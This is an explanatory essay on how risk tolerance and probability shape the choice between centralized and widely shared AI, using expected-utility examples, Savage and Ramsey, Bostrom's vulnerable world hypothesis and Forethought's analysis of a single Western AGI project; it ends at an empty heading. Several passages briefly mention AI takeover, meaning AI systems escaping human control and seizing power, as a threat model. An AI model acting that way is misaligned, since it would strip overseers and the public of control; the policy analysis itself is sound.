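# Risk tolerance and probability in the choice between centralized and widely shared AI

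## The choice and a worked example with shared probabilities

Centralization and diffusion are two broad answers to who should hold powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Centralization means keeping the most capable AI systems in the hands of one or a few controlled actors, public or private, while diffusion means letting many actors build, hold or freely use capable systems. The main fear about diffusion is a proliferation catastrophe, meaning mass death that happens because many actors, or uncontrolled systems, hold dangerous AI capabilities. The main fear about centralization is lasting tyranny, meaning oppressive rule that AI makes very hard to remove.

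Much of the argument is about how likely these disasters are. In one exchange in *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, both speakers treat human extinction as unacceptable but differ over whether advanced AI can stay controllable. Their disagreement is about facts and forecasts, so better evidence could in principle settle it.

Choosing a policy requires value judgments as well as probabilities. People must judge how bad each disaster would be and how much good they would give up to make it less likely. Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still choose differently, perhaps because one thinks a decade of slower medical progress is a small sacrifice for safety and the other thinks it is a terrible one. Risk tolerance means how much risk a person or society will accept, whatever combination of values leads them to accept it.

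### The range of options in 2026

Most real proposals fall somewhere between a single project and free release. Where they fall depends a lot on who holds a model's weights, the billions of numerical settings it learns from data in training. As Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* explains, a company that keeps the weights and sells access through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude can monitor its users, restrict them or cut them off. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power and expertise can download, run and modify the model. These "open-weight" models are the usual example of diffusion.

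Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter in favour of open weights, published on 24 July and signed by more than 270 companies and organizations by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition keeps the gains from going to only a few. They also argue that each of a small number of closed models would be a single point of failure. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In their view this doesn't justify a ban, partly because defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human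 Rights Foundation, gives the more political reason that a dissident who runs a model on her own machine doesn't have to send her protest plans to a company, where a government can demand them.

The other end of the range is a single project. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the existing firms in public ownership. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers an international project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, calls the proposal closer to work in progress than to a finished position. In Forethought's *What an international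 project to develop AGI should look like*, he expects most of the gains to come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI development, in law or in practice, and from limiting the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. The founding members in his summary, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, are the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all frontier training runs (the training of the most capable new models) outside the project.

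Both sides recognize the disaster that the other fears. MacAskill includes a safeguard against tyranny in a proposal for centralization, and the signatories of the open-weights letter admit the hazard of releases that nobody can recall. The more technical literature also considers both kinds of risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says a downside of a global project is that it could become powerful compared to any single signatory state, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs racing between developers against concentration of power and the security of the weights.

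Several options lie in between.

- Under licensing, a developer needs permission from a public authority before it trains or deploys a powerful model. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* is a call for a licensing system of this kind, with independent testing and a legal power to halt deployment, none of which the United States has for frontier AI.
- A lighter version leaves developers free by default and lets a public body stop particular models. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has circulated a draft bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model that poses an imminent risk above a stated level of harm, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would also give the government authority to halt dangerous deployments, as The News International's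 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes. By mid-October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law.
- With staged access, a developer keeps the weights, admits a small group of vetted users first, and widens the group as testing goes on. It can still change its mind.
- Release of weights can also follow a timetable. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* sets out a trade in which AI companies get protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, and in return publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations.
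- Governments can work through the chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways to require several parties' consent before a risky training run, and they list concentration of power among the risks of their own approach.

Putting all of these on one line is a simplification. A single project could sell access to billions of people, and a hundred rival companies could all keep their weights secret. A country could centralize the frontier and share everything behind it widely. Truthout describes that two-tier arrangement as emerging from two letters from the summer of 2026. One is the open-weights letter. In the other, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. The letters mostly concern different levels of the industry, so they are less opposed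 than they look.

### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when one doesn't know what will happen. An outcome, in this theory, is a way things could turn out that matters to the person choosing. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is if one takes a given act, and its utility is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

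EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if one does A, and U(o) is its utility. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. For one person, taking the umbrella means being dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the first person should take the umbrella. A second person faces the same probability of rain but assigns a utility of 2 to being wet, 4 to being dry but encumbered, and 8 to being dry and free. For this person, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the second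 person should leave it at home.

Both people accept the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order. They make opposite choices only because they disagree about how much better or worse each outcome is than the others.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any choice. A utility of 0 can therefore mark the worst outcome under discussion rather than a neutral one.

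Gambles give those gaps a concrete meaning. The standard theory includes an axiom called continuity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) roughly states it, for any best, middle and worst option, a person finds some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. If the best outcome has utility 100 and the worst has 0, giving a middle outcome a utility of 97 means being indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 97% chance of the best with a 3% chance of the worst.

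Most contemporary decision theorists interpret utilities as representing a person's preferences. The philosopher John Broome interprets them as measuring how good the outcomes are, which seems more natural for public policy. Someone has to supply the utilities under either interpretation.

### The example

The numbers below are invented, and their only purpose is to keep the probabilities fixed while the values change. A government must choose between centralizing AI and diffusing it. If all goes well, centralizing gives people restricted benefits from AI, and diffusing gives them wide benefits. Either policy can end in lasting tyranny or in a proliferation catastrophe. Both disasters are tail outcomes, meaning they have low probability and extreme severity.

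| Outcome | Utility | Probability if centralized | Probability if diffused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide benefits | 100 | 0% | 94% |
| Restricted benefits | 97 | 95% | 0% |
| Lasting tyranny | 40 | 4% | 1% |
| Proliferation catastrophe | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| Expected utility | | 93.75 | 94.40 |

The sum for centralizing is 0.95 × 97 + 0.04 × 40 + 0.01 × 0 = 93.75. The sum for diffusing is 0.94 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 + 0.05 × 0 = 94.40, which is 0.65 higher.

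The margin is the difference between two larger quantities. If restricted benefits had the same utility as wide ones, centralizing would score 96.60 and lead by 2.20, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points while raising the chance of tyranny by three, and tyranny is less bad than catastrophe at these utilities. But restriction also removes 3 units of utility with a probability of 95%, an expected loss of 2.85. This loss represents the foregone benefits, meaning the good that AI would have done if no one had restricted or delayed it.

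A second adviser accepts every probability in the table and assigns the same values to tyranny and catastrophe, but values restricted benefits at 98 instead of 97. The expected loss from restriction falls to 1.90. Centralizing now has an expected utility of 94.70, compared with 94.40 for sharing, so the second adviser should recommend centralizing. The two options are equal when restricted benefits are valued at about 97.7.

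A one-point difference on a 100-point scale looks more significant when it is read as a gamble. An adviser who puts restricted benefits at 97 would accept up to a 3% chance of mass death to have wide benefits instead of restricted ones. At 98 the adviser would accept no more than 2%, and the choice switches at about 2.3%. Two thoughtful people could end up on different sides of that threshold, and either would find it hard to say with confidence which side they are on.

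The numbers were picked to make the result close, and it is about as sensitive to probabilities as to values. If the chance of catastrophe under diffusion rises from 5% to 6%, and the chance of wide benefits falls by one percentage point, diffusing scores 93.40 under the first adviser's utilities, below the 93.75 for centralizing. So someone who hears only the two recommendations can't tell whether the advisers disagree about probabilities or about values.

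The real probabilities are much less settled than those in the table. According to the Common Dreams article, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%. That is far above anything in the example, but it covers a loosely described set of outcomes and doesn't separate a world that centralizes AI from one that shares it widely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent loss of human influence, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. The example also treats the choice as final. In practice, a government can loosen a restriction later, but nobody can recall published weights, which gives some reason to wait before publishing them.

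### Where values enter

The 2022 Stanford entry divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining them. Value judgments can affect all three, and people make some of those judgments before they write down the table.

- The badness of each worst case is a judgement about how tyranny compares with mass death, which the example fixes at 40 against 0 and which other people would fix elsewhere, some of them below zero.
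- The worth of foregone benefits is the gap between 97 and 100, and it depends partly on curvature (γ), or how fast the value of extra consumption or extra life falls as one has more of it.
- Risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble, over and above their probability and badness; the philosopher Lara Buchak's rule of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) adds a function for it.
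- Ambiguity attitude is how a person chooses when the probabilities are known only as a range, say 1% to 10% where the table has 5%.
- A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm beyond which a society or a company does not accept an activity.
- Scale aversion means counting one accident with many deaths as worse than many accidents with the same total.
- The choice of default matters because of omission bias, which is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm that results from not acting, and status quo bias, which is preferring an option because it is the present state of affairs.
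- Somebody's values have to go into the table, and developers, governments, voters and the people who would bear the harm may all fill it in differently.

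## Whether probability and value can be told apart

Probability and value are separate in the sense that a person can change one and keep the other. The second adviser, for example, accepted every probability but changed the value assigned to restricted benefits.

One recommendation isn't enough to show which of the two a person has changed, but a larger set of choices might be.

### From choices to numbers

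The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, proposed to measure a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The surer the traveller is, the less far he will walk to ask. Suppose the right destination is worth 100 to him and the wrong one 0, and the most trouble he would take to ask is 20 on the same scale. Ramsey's formula then gives his degree of belief as 1 − 20/100, or 80%.

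That calculation takes the traveller's values as given. To infer both values and beliefs from a person's choices, Ramsey started with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake. The result of a coin toss usually works. The method then has three steps.

1. Check that the person believes the neutral proposition to degree one half. She prefers outcome A to outcome B, but doesn't mind whether a gamble gives her A on heads and B on tails or the other way round.
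2. Use the coin to compare gaps in value. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A + D = B + C, so the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D. Enough of these comparisons produce a utility scale.
3. Use the scale to measure any other belief. If she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if p is true and C if p is false, her degree of belief in p is (A − C)/(B − C).

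The third step reverses the worked example, in which a known 3% risk of mass death fixed the utility of restricted benefits at 97. Here the utilities are known instead, with wide benefits at 100, restricted benefits at 97 and mass death at 0. If an adviser is indifferent between restricted benefits for certain and a policy that brings wide benefits unless mass death occurs, the adviser must be 97% confident that it won't occur.

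Ramsey assumed that people act to get the most expected value. He thought this psychology was false but useful, like Newtonian mechanics. He also assumed, in a footnote, that for any level of value there is a possible world with that value in which p is true, and another in which p is false. This second assumption is harmless when p is a claim about roads, but when p is "an engineered pandemic kills billions", his method needs a possible world that contains the pandemic and is still as good as one with wide benefits.

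The statistician Leonard Savage published the most influential version of this approach in 1954. He distinguished states of the world, consequences and acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a cook is deciding whether to add another egg to an omelette. The states are that the egg is fresh or rotten, the acts are to add it or not, and the consequences are a large omelette, a ruined one or a small one. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, then exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit for utility, represent her as maximizing expected utility. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequences when some event doesn't occur, the preference between them should depend only on their consequences when it does.

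Savage's method of inferring a person's beliefs from her choices relies heavily on two other axioms. His third postulate requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it in every state that matters to her choices. His fourth requires that if she would rather bet on event E than on event F for one prize, she would do so for any prize. An observer can then rank events by how likely she thinks they are, based on which ones she prefers to bet on.

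### Different numbers behind the same choice

Suppose one official thinks a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would destroy 100 units of value. Another thinks it has a 4% chance and would destroy 50. Both expect a loss of 2 units. Both will accept a safeguard that removes the risk if it means losing 1.9 units, and neither will if it means losing 2.1.

The two officials' choices diverge when they learn something new. If both accept a new study that puts the chance at 3%, the first official's expected loss rises to 3 and the second's falls to 1.5. The first will now pay 2.1 for the safeguard, while the second will no longer pay 1.9.

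Offering the two officials a bet beforehand may not tell them apart, because the odds each will accept also depend on how much money would be worth to them after the disaster. Fair odds against the disaster are 49 to 1 for the first official and 24 to 1 for the second. If someone offers 30 to 1, the second should bet on the disaster and the first shouldn't, provided that money would be worth as much to the second official after the disaster as without one. If it would be worth about half as much, the second official will also want odds of about 49 to 1, and the bet won't distinguish them.

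Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state in which the person gets it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, gives a general way to produce such pairs, which is to multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The products of probability and utility keep their relative sizes, so every choice stays the same. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, also find that Savage's framework no longer yields a single set of probabilities once utilities may depend on events.

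Savage's uniqueness result holds only if one has already decided to use a utility function that is the same in every state. The economist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), with a case that Baccelli works out in detail. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon, so his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. Suppose he really thinks the chance of success is 50%.

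- If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, he bets as though the operation had a two-thirds chance of success. His preferences obey all of Savage's axioms, so nothing warns the theorist that the figure is wrong.
- If nothing at all would matter to him after her death, he bets as though she couldn't die. Again, he breaks no axiom.
- If her death would make him more cautious, his bets contradict each other. Baccelli makes the utility of x dollars equal to x if she lives and √x if she dies. Mr. Smith would then rather stake a $100 prize on a 10% event in which she lives than on the 50% event that she dies (10 against 5). With a $9 prize he prefers the second bet (0.9 against 1.5). This violates Savage's fourth postulate, though there is nothing irrational about becoming more cautious after a bereavement.

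Bets on an AI catastrophe would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse. A forecaster who puts the chance at 5% and expects money to be worth a tenth as much afterwards will bet as though the chance were about 0.5%. A forecaster who expects the catastrophe to kill her has no reason to bet on it at any odds, unless she cares about her heirs.

A separate difficulty is that the person may be able to influence the event. Baccelli's example is an archer who is offered $100 if he misses the target. He may take the bet and miss on purpose, so we can infer little from his bet about his confidence in his aim. A government's AI policy also affects whether there is a catastrophe, so the worked example gives different probabilities for each policy. To fit the example into Savage's framework, one would have to define the states as facts that the policy doesn't change, such as whether some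 group exists that would use a freely available model to kill millions.

Savage responded to the Mr. Smith example by redescribing the consequences, replacing "$50" with "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli objects that the theory then has to consider impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where the operation failed. He prefers a method from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, who ask the person to compare hypothetical lotteries that state the probability of each combination of event and prize. Her own beliefs about the event then don't affect her answers, which measure only her utilities. Once the utilities are known, her ordinary choices reveal her probabilities, unless nothing matters to her after the event. However, nobody could observe these comparisons as actual choices, because people can't choose what to believe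 about an operation. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two systems of axioms for state-dependent preferences and finds that only one guarantees a unique probability.

It matters which pair of numbers is right, because a government that consults an expert wants her opinion of the world rather than a prediction of her bets. The example of the two officials shows that the difference also matters as soon as new evidence arrives. One could object that probabilities only represent betting behaviour, as some theorists hold, in which case there may be no fact about which pair is right. Baccelli also accepts that the standard pair usually predicts an individual's choices just as well.

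So we can't infer from a preference for centralization that an adviser thinks catastrophe is likely. The second adviser values restricted benefits at 98, puts the chance of catastrophe under diffusion at 5%, and favours centralizing by 0.30. A third adviser favours it by the same amount but keeps the value of restricted benefits at 97 and raises the chance of catastrophe to 5.95%, lowering the chance of wide benefits to compensate.

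People can also build caution into the probabilities they state, so a stated probability may differ from what the person believes. Suppose the second adviser believes the probability is 5% but reports 5.95% to be on the safe side. If the government combines that figure with the same adviser's 98 for restricted benefits, it counts the adviser's caution twice, and the lead for centralizing grows from 0.30 to 1.25.

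### Whether experts can leave values out

Even an honest expert may be unable to keep values out of her advice. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of science in general:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
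4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We demand much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that figure was high enough. In the same way, a company that declares its model unable to help anyone build a biological weapon has decided how much testing is enough.

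Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample of polio vaccine to assess the hypothesis that the whole batch is free of active virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child from the batch, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence could be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict of "accept" or "reject" serves both. Using the physician's stricter standard for everyone doesn't help, because it gives the vet the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each apply their own utilities, or else make a separate decision for each.

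This applies well to AI. An estimate of how much a model would help someone make a pathogen is relevant to whether to publish the weights, sell access to the public, or give access to a few vetted biologists. The consequences of a mistake differ across these decisions, so a single verdict of "safe" would be too strict for some or too lax for others.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. A scientist who reports that the probability is p, he said, has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and must have decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He insisted only that they didn't support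 the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Rudner's rejoinder has some merit. Although having a degree of belief doesn't require deciding whether to accept anything, publishing a number involves decisions such as when to stop collecting evidence and how to round. With the first adviser's utilities, the better policy switches from diffusing to centralizing when the chance of catastrophe under diffusion passes 5.65%, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 5.5% but reports "about 6%" changes the recommendation to centralizing.

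Still, she can fix that by reporting another decimal place, whereas someone who hears only "safe" can't recover the probability behind it. Jeffrey's advice seems to remove most, though not all, of the expert's values from the report. Steele is less optimistic in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends a strengthened version, on which science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons that come with the job.

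### Asking for the two inputs separately

The simplest remedy is to ask about probability and value separately. An interviewer can ask an adviser how likely a catastrophe is under each policy, and then which policy she would choose if the chance were 1%, 5% or 10%. The second question supplies the probability, much as Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries do, so her answer depends on her values and not on her forecast. But she is only saying what she would choose, and she may not know what she would really do. A survey that asks only for a probability, or only for a preferred policy, can't separate values from forecasts.

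Scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts once the result is in, give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 5% chance and reports 5% expects a score of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. If she reports 10% to be safe, she expects 0.0500. Under the Brier score, reporting one's actual belief always gives the best expected score.

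Scoring rules work only for a forecaster who cares solely about her expected score. If she cares more about which policy the government adopts, a slightly worse score won't stop her from inflating her estimate. Baccelli notes that standard scoring rules already have trouble with people who aren't risk-neutral, and that state-dependent utility makes this worse. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be nobody left to score the forecast. Scoring rules are more useful for smaller, frequent events, such as a new model passing a particular test by a given date.

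When people disagree about both inputs, an analyst can show how the result depends on each. The table below does this for the worked example. Each entry is the expected utility of diffusing minus that of centralizing, so a positive number favours diffusion. When the chance of catastrophe changes, the chance of wide benefits changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and everything else stays the same.

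| Utility of restricted benefits | 4% catastrophe if diffused | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | +2.60 | +1.60 | +0.60 | −0.40 |
| 97 | +1.65 | +0.65 | −0.35 | −1.35 |
| 98 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −1.30 | −2.30 |
| 99 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −2.25 | −3.25 |

People who favour the same policy may disagree about both value and probability. Someone with a value of 96 and a 6% estimate of the chance of catastrophe favours diffusion by 0.60, and someone with a value of 98 and a 4% estimate favours it by 0.70. If both then accept a study that puts the chance at 5%, the first still favours diffusion but the second switches to centralization, even though the second person's estimate has risen by only one percentage point.

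## Two opposed worst cases: proliferation catastrophe and lasting tyranny

The worked example puts lasting tyranny at 40, on a scale where a proliferation catastrophe is 0 and wide benefits are 100. If the first adviser put tyranny at 62 instead, the recommendation would switch from diffusion to centralization, even with every forecast unchanged. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how bad each disaster is judged to be relative to the other. It also depends on how much of one risk a government has to accept to reduce the other, which is mostly a question of fact.

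### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson studied the factual side in a December 2024 note for Forethought on whether the West should have one AGI project or several. They call the note rough. They consider how a merger would affect racing between developers, the concentration of power, and information security, which here mainly means preventing theft of a model's weights.

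Competing developers have a reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. A merger would end much of the racing between Western companies, but regulation could also end some of it, and competition has benefits, such as giving companies a reason to scrutinize each other's systems. A merger could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead, and a long lead would give the country time to pause at the dangerous moment. But China might centralize in response, or blockade Taiwan, and a government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to stop.

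The effect on power is clearer. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, fewer outside experts able to expose malpractice, and closer ties to the US government. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave everyone else weaker. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt the models and compete to sell access. These checks would be easier to reverse than market pressure because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, they would be matters of policy, whereas a company that has rivals must sell good products to survive.

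A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it is a more tempting target and might draw attacks earlier. The government could also require strong security from several companies.

They conclude that the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. One of the ways they say they could be wrong is that the danger of AI takeover (AI systems escaping human control and seizing power) or of world-ending technologies spreading may outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They doubt this but haven't modelled it, and they put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) below 10%.

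This is probably the most serious objection to their best guess. Who controls a powerful AI matters only if someone controls it, so people who think AI takeover is likely have less reason to worry about dictators. Suppose, with invented figures, that centralizing lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point and raises the chance of dictatorship by three. Centralizing is then worthwhile only if takeover is more than three times as bad as dictatorship. If takeover is initially five times as likely, and centralizing removes the same fraction of that risk, the reduction is five points, and centralizing is worthwhile even if takeover is only two-thirds as bad.

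The points in dispute are therefore of different kinds:

| Point in dispute | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| How much China would speed up if the US merged its projects | Empirical |
| Whether a government can secure several projects as well as one | Empirical |
| Whether a powerful project would obey its own checks | Empirical |
| How likely AI takeover is | Empirical |
| How bad a permanent dictatorship is compared with takeover or mass death | Value |
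| How much it matters that many people, and not a few, shape the future | Value |
| Whether centralizing is better overall | Both |

Most of the note concerns the empirical rows, but Hadshar and Davidson also ask whether a better chance of beating China would be worth a higher risk of dictatorship in America. They call such trade-offs really hard.

### The case for strong central control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a history where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would fail because the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it, and the ingredients are too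 common to remove.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems.
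- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

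Bostrom argues that reducing the number of dangerous people without increasing control would help little. If a new weapon lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill a million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the number of people willing to use it would then cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because the remaining half would usually be enough to cause the catastrophe. He thinks a general solution needs extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device around their neck that uploads video and sound for AI to check. This would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

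He also argues against waiting until the danger is visible. A dangerous result could be used within hours or days of its publication, while a surveillance system takes years to build.

The urn also supports an argument against having many AI projects. If each new AGI is a draw, more projects mean more draws. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of producing a system that causes a catastrophe. Ten independent projects would then carry a combined risk of about 18%. The argument is weaker if the projects aren't independent. If all ten use the same training method, they may all be safe or all be unsafe, and the extra draws add much less risk.

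Bostrom raises several objections to his own case. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad enough ideology captured it, it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better system. Even a surveillance system that a government builds and leaves switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone else could turn it on. He answers that building such a system carefully in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one built in a crisis, and that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. But he does not judge how these considerations balance overall.

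Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons but still opposes centralizing access, because doing so lets a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He also rejects openness at all costs, and proposes a well-funded research commons. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likens a single successful AGI project that could control the rest of the world to the ring in Tolkien's novels. It is openly one-sided but concedes that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

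These replies don't refute the hypothesis, because a person could accept it and still think that the remedy is too likely to be abused, or that the abuse would be worse than the catastrophe the remedy is meant to prevent. Bostrom's argument also needs a further step to support centralized AI. He says that restricting access to materials works against some threats but fails when the ingredients are widely available. Restricting access to model weights should therefore help only while others can't train comparable models, although he thinks that even a few years' delay could leave time for other defences.

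### A model with two risks

A small model shows how the comparison of the two disasters turns into a policy. Let c be the degree of centralization, from 0 for complete diffusion to 1 for a single controlled project. Let K be the loss from a proliferation catastrophe and T the loss from lasting tyranny, both measured from a good outcome. Assume that at most one of them happens, with these probabilities:

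P(catastrophe) = 0.1(1 − c)²

P(tyranny) = 0.1c²

Each risk is 10% at its worst and zero at the opposite extreme. Because both formulas use squares, the first steps away from either extreme reduce risk the most. Moving from c = 0 to c = 0.1 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8.1% and adds only a 0.1% chance of tyranny. This assumption would be reasonable if a few models or users account for most of the danger and a government can restrict those first.

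The expected loss is

L(c) = 0.1(1 − c)²K + 0.1c²T

Its slope is −0.2(1 − c)K + 0.2cT. Setting this to zero gives c(K + T) = K, so the best policy is

c = K/(K + T)

The slope rises with c, so this is a minimum of the loss. Replacing the squares with straight lines, 0.1(1 − c) and 0.1c, changes the expected loss to 0.1K + 0.1c(T − K). That slope is constant, so the best policy is an extreme unless K and T are equal.

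| Losses | Best c with squares | Chance of catastrophe at that c | Chance of tyranny at that c | Best c with straight lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe three times as bad | 0.75 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 1 |
| K = 100, T = 60, as in the worked example | 0.63 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 2.5% | 2.5% | Any |
| Tyranny three times as bad | 0.25 | 5.6% | 0.6% | 0 |

Suppose two people agree that K is 100, but the first puts T at 99 and the second at 101. With squared terms, the first wants c = 0.5025 and the second wants c = 0.4975, which are practically the same policy. With linear terms, the first wants complete centralization and the second wants complete diffusion, so people with nearly identical values can want opposite policies.

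But neither expects to lose much more under the other's preferred policy. The person who puts T at 99 expects a loss of 9.9 from full centralization and 10 from full diffusion. If the risks are linear, the two are arguing over a difference of about 1% in expected loss.

The shape of the curves also affects how well a compromise works. Suppose one person has K = 75 and T = 25, and another has the reverse. With squares, each expects a loss of about 1.9 from their own favourite policy, 2.5 from c = 0.5, and 4.4 from the other's favourite, so compromising adds only about 0.6 to each person's expected loss. With straight lines, the figures are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, so the loss from compromising is halfway between the losses from the two favourite policies.

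Bostrom's claim about dangerous people suggests a third shape for the catastrophe curve. If halving the number of people with access removes only about a tenth of the risk, most of the benefit comes from excluding the last few. The formula P(catastrophe) = 0.1(1 − c³) roughly fits, since it falls by an eighth at c = 0.5. If the tyranny curve is still 0.1c² and both losses are 100, the expected loss is 10 at either extreme but 11.25 in the middle. Half-measures are then the worst of the three options because they add some risk of tyranny while leaving most of the risk of catastrophe. Whether risk falls early or late as access narrows is an empirical question, and it may matter more to the choice between moderate and extreme policies than any difference in values.

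Here too, a different forecast can lead to the same policy as a different value judgment. If the highest possible chance of catastrophe were 30% instead of 10%, a person who thought the two disasters equally bad would also choose c = 0.75.

### Where the trade-off fails

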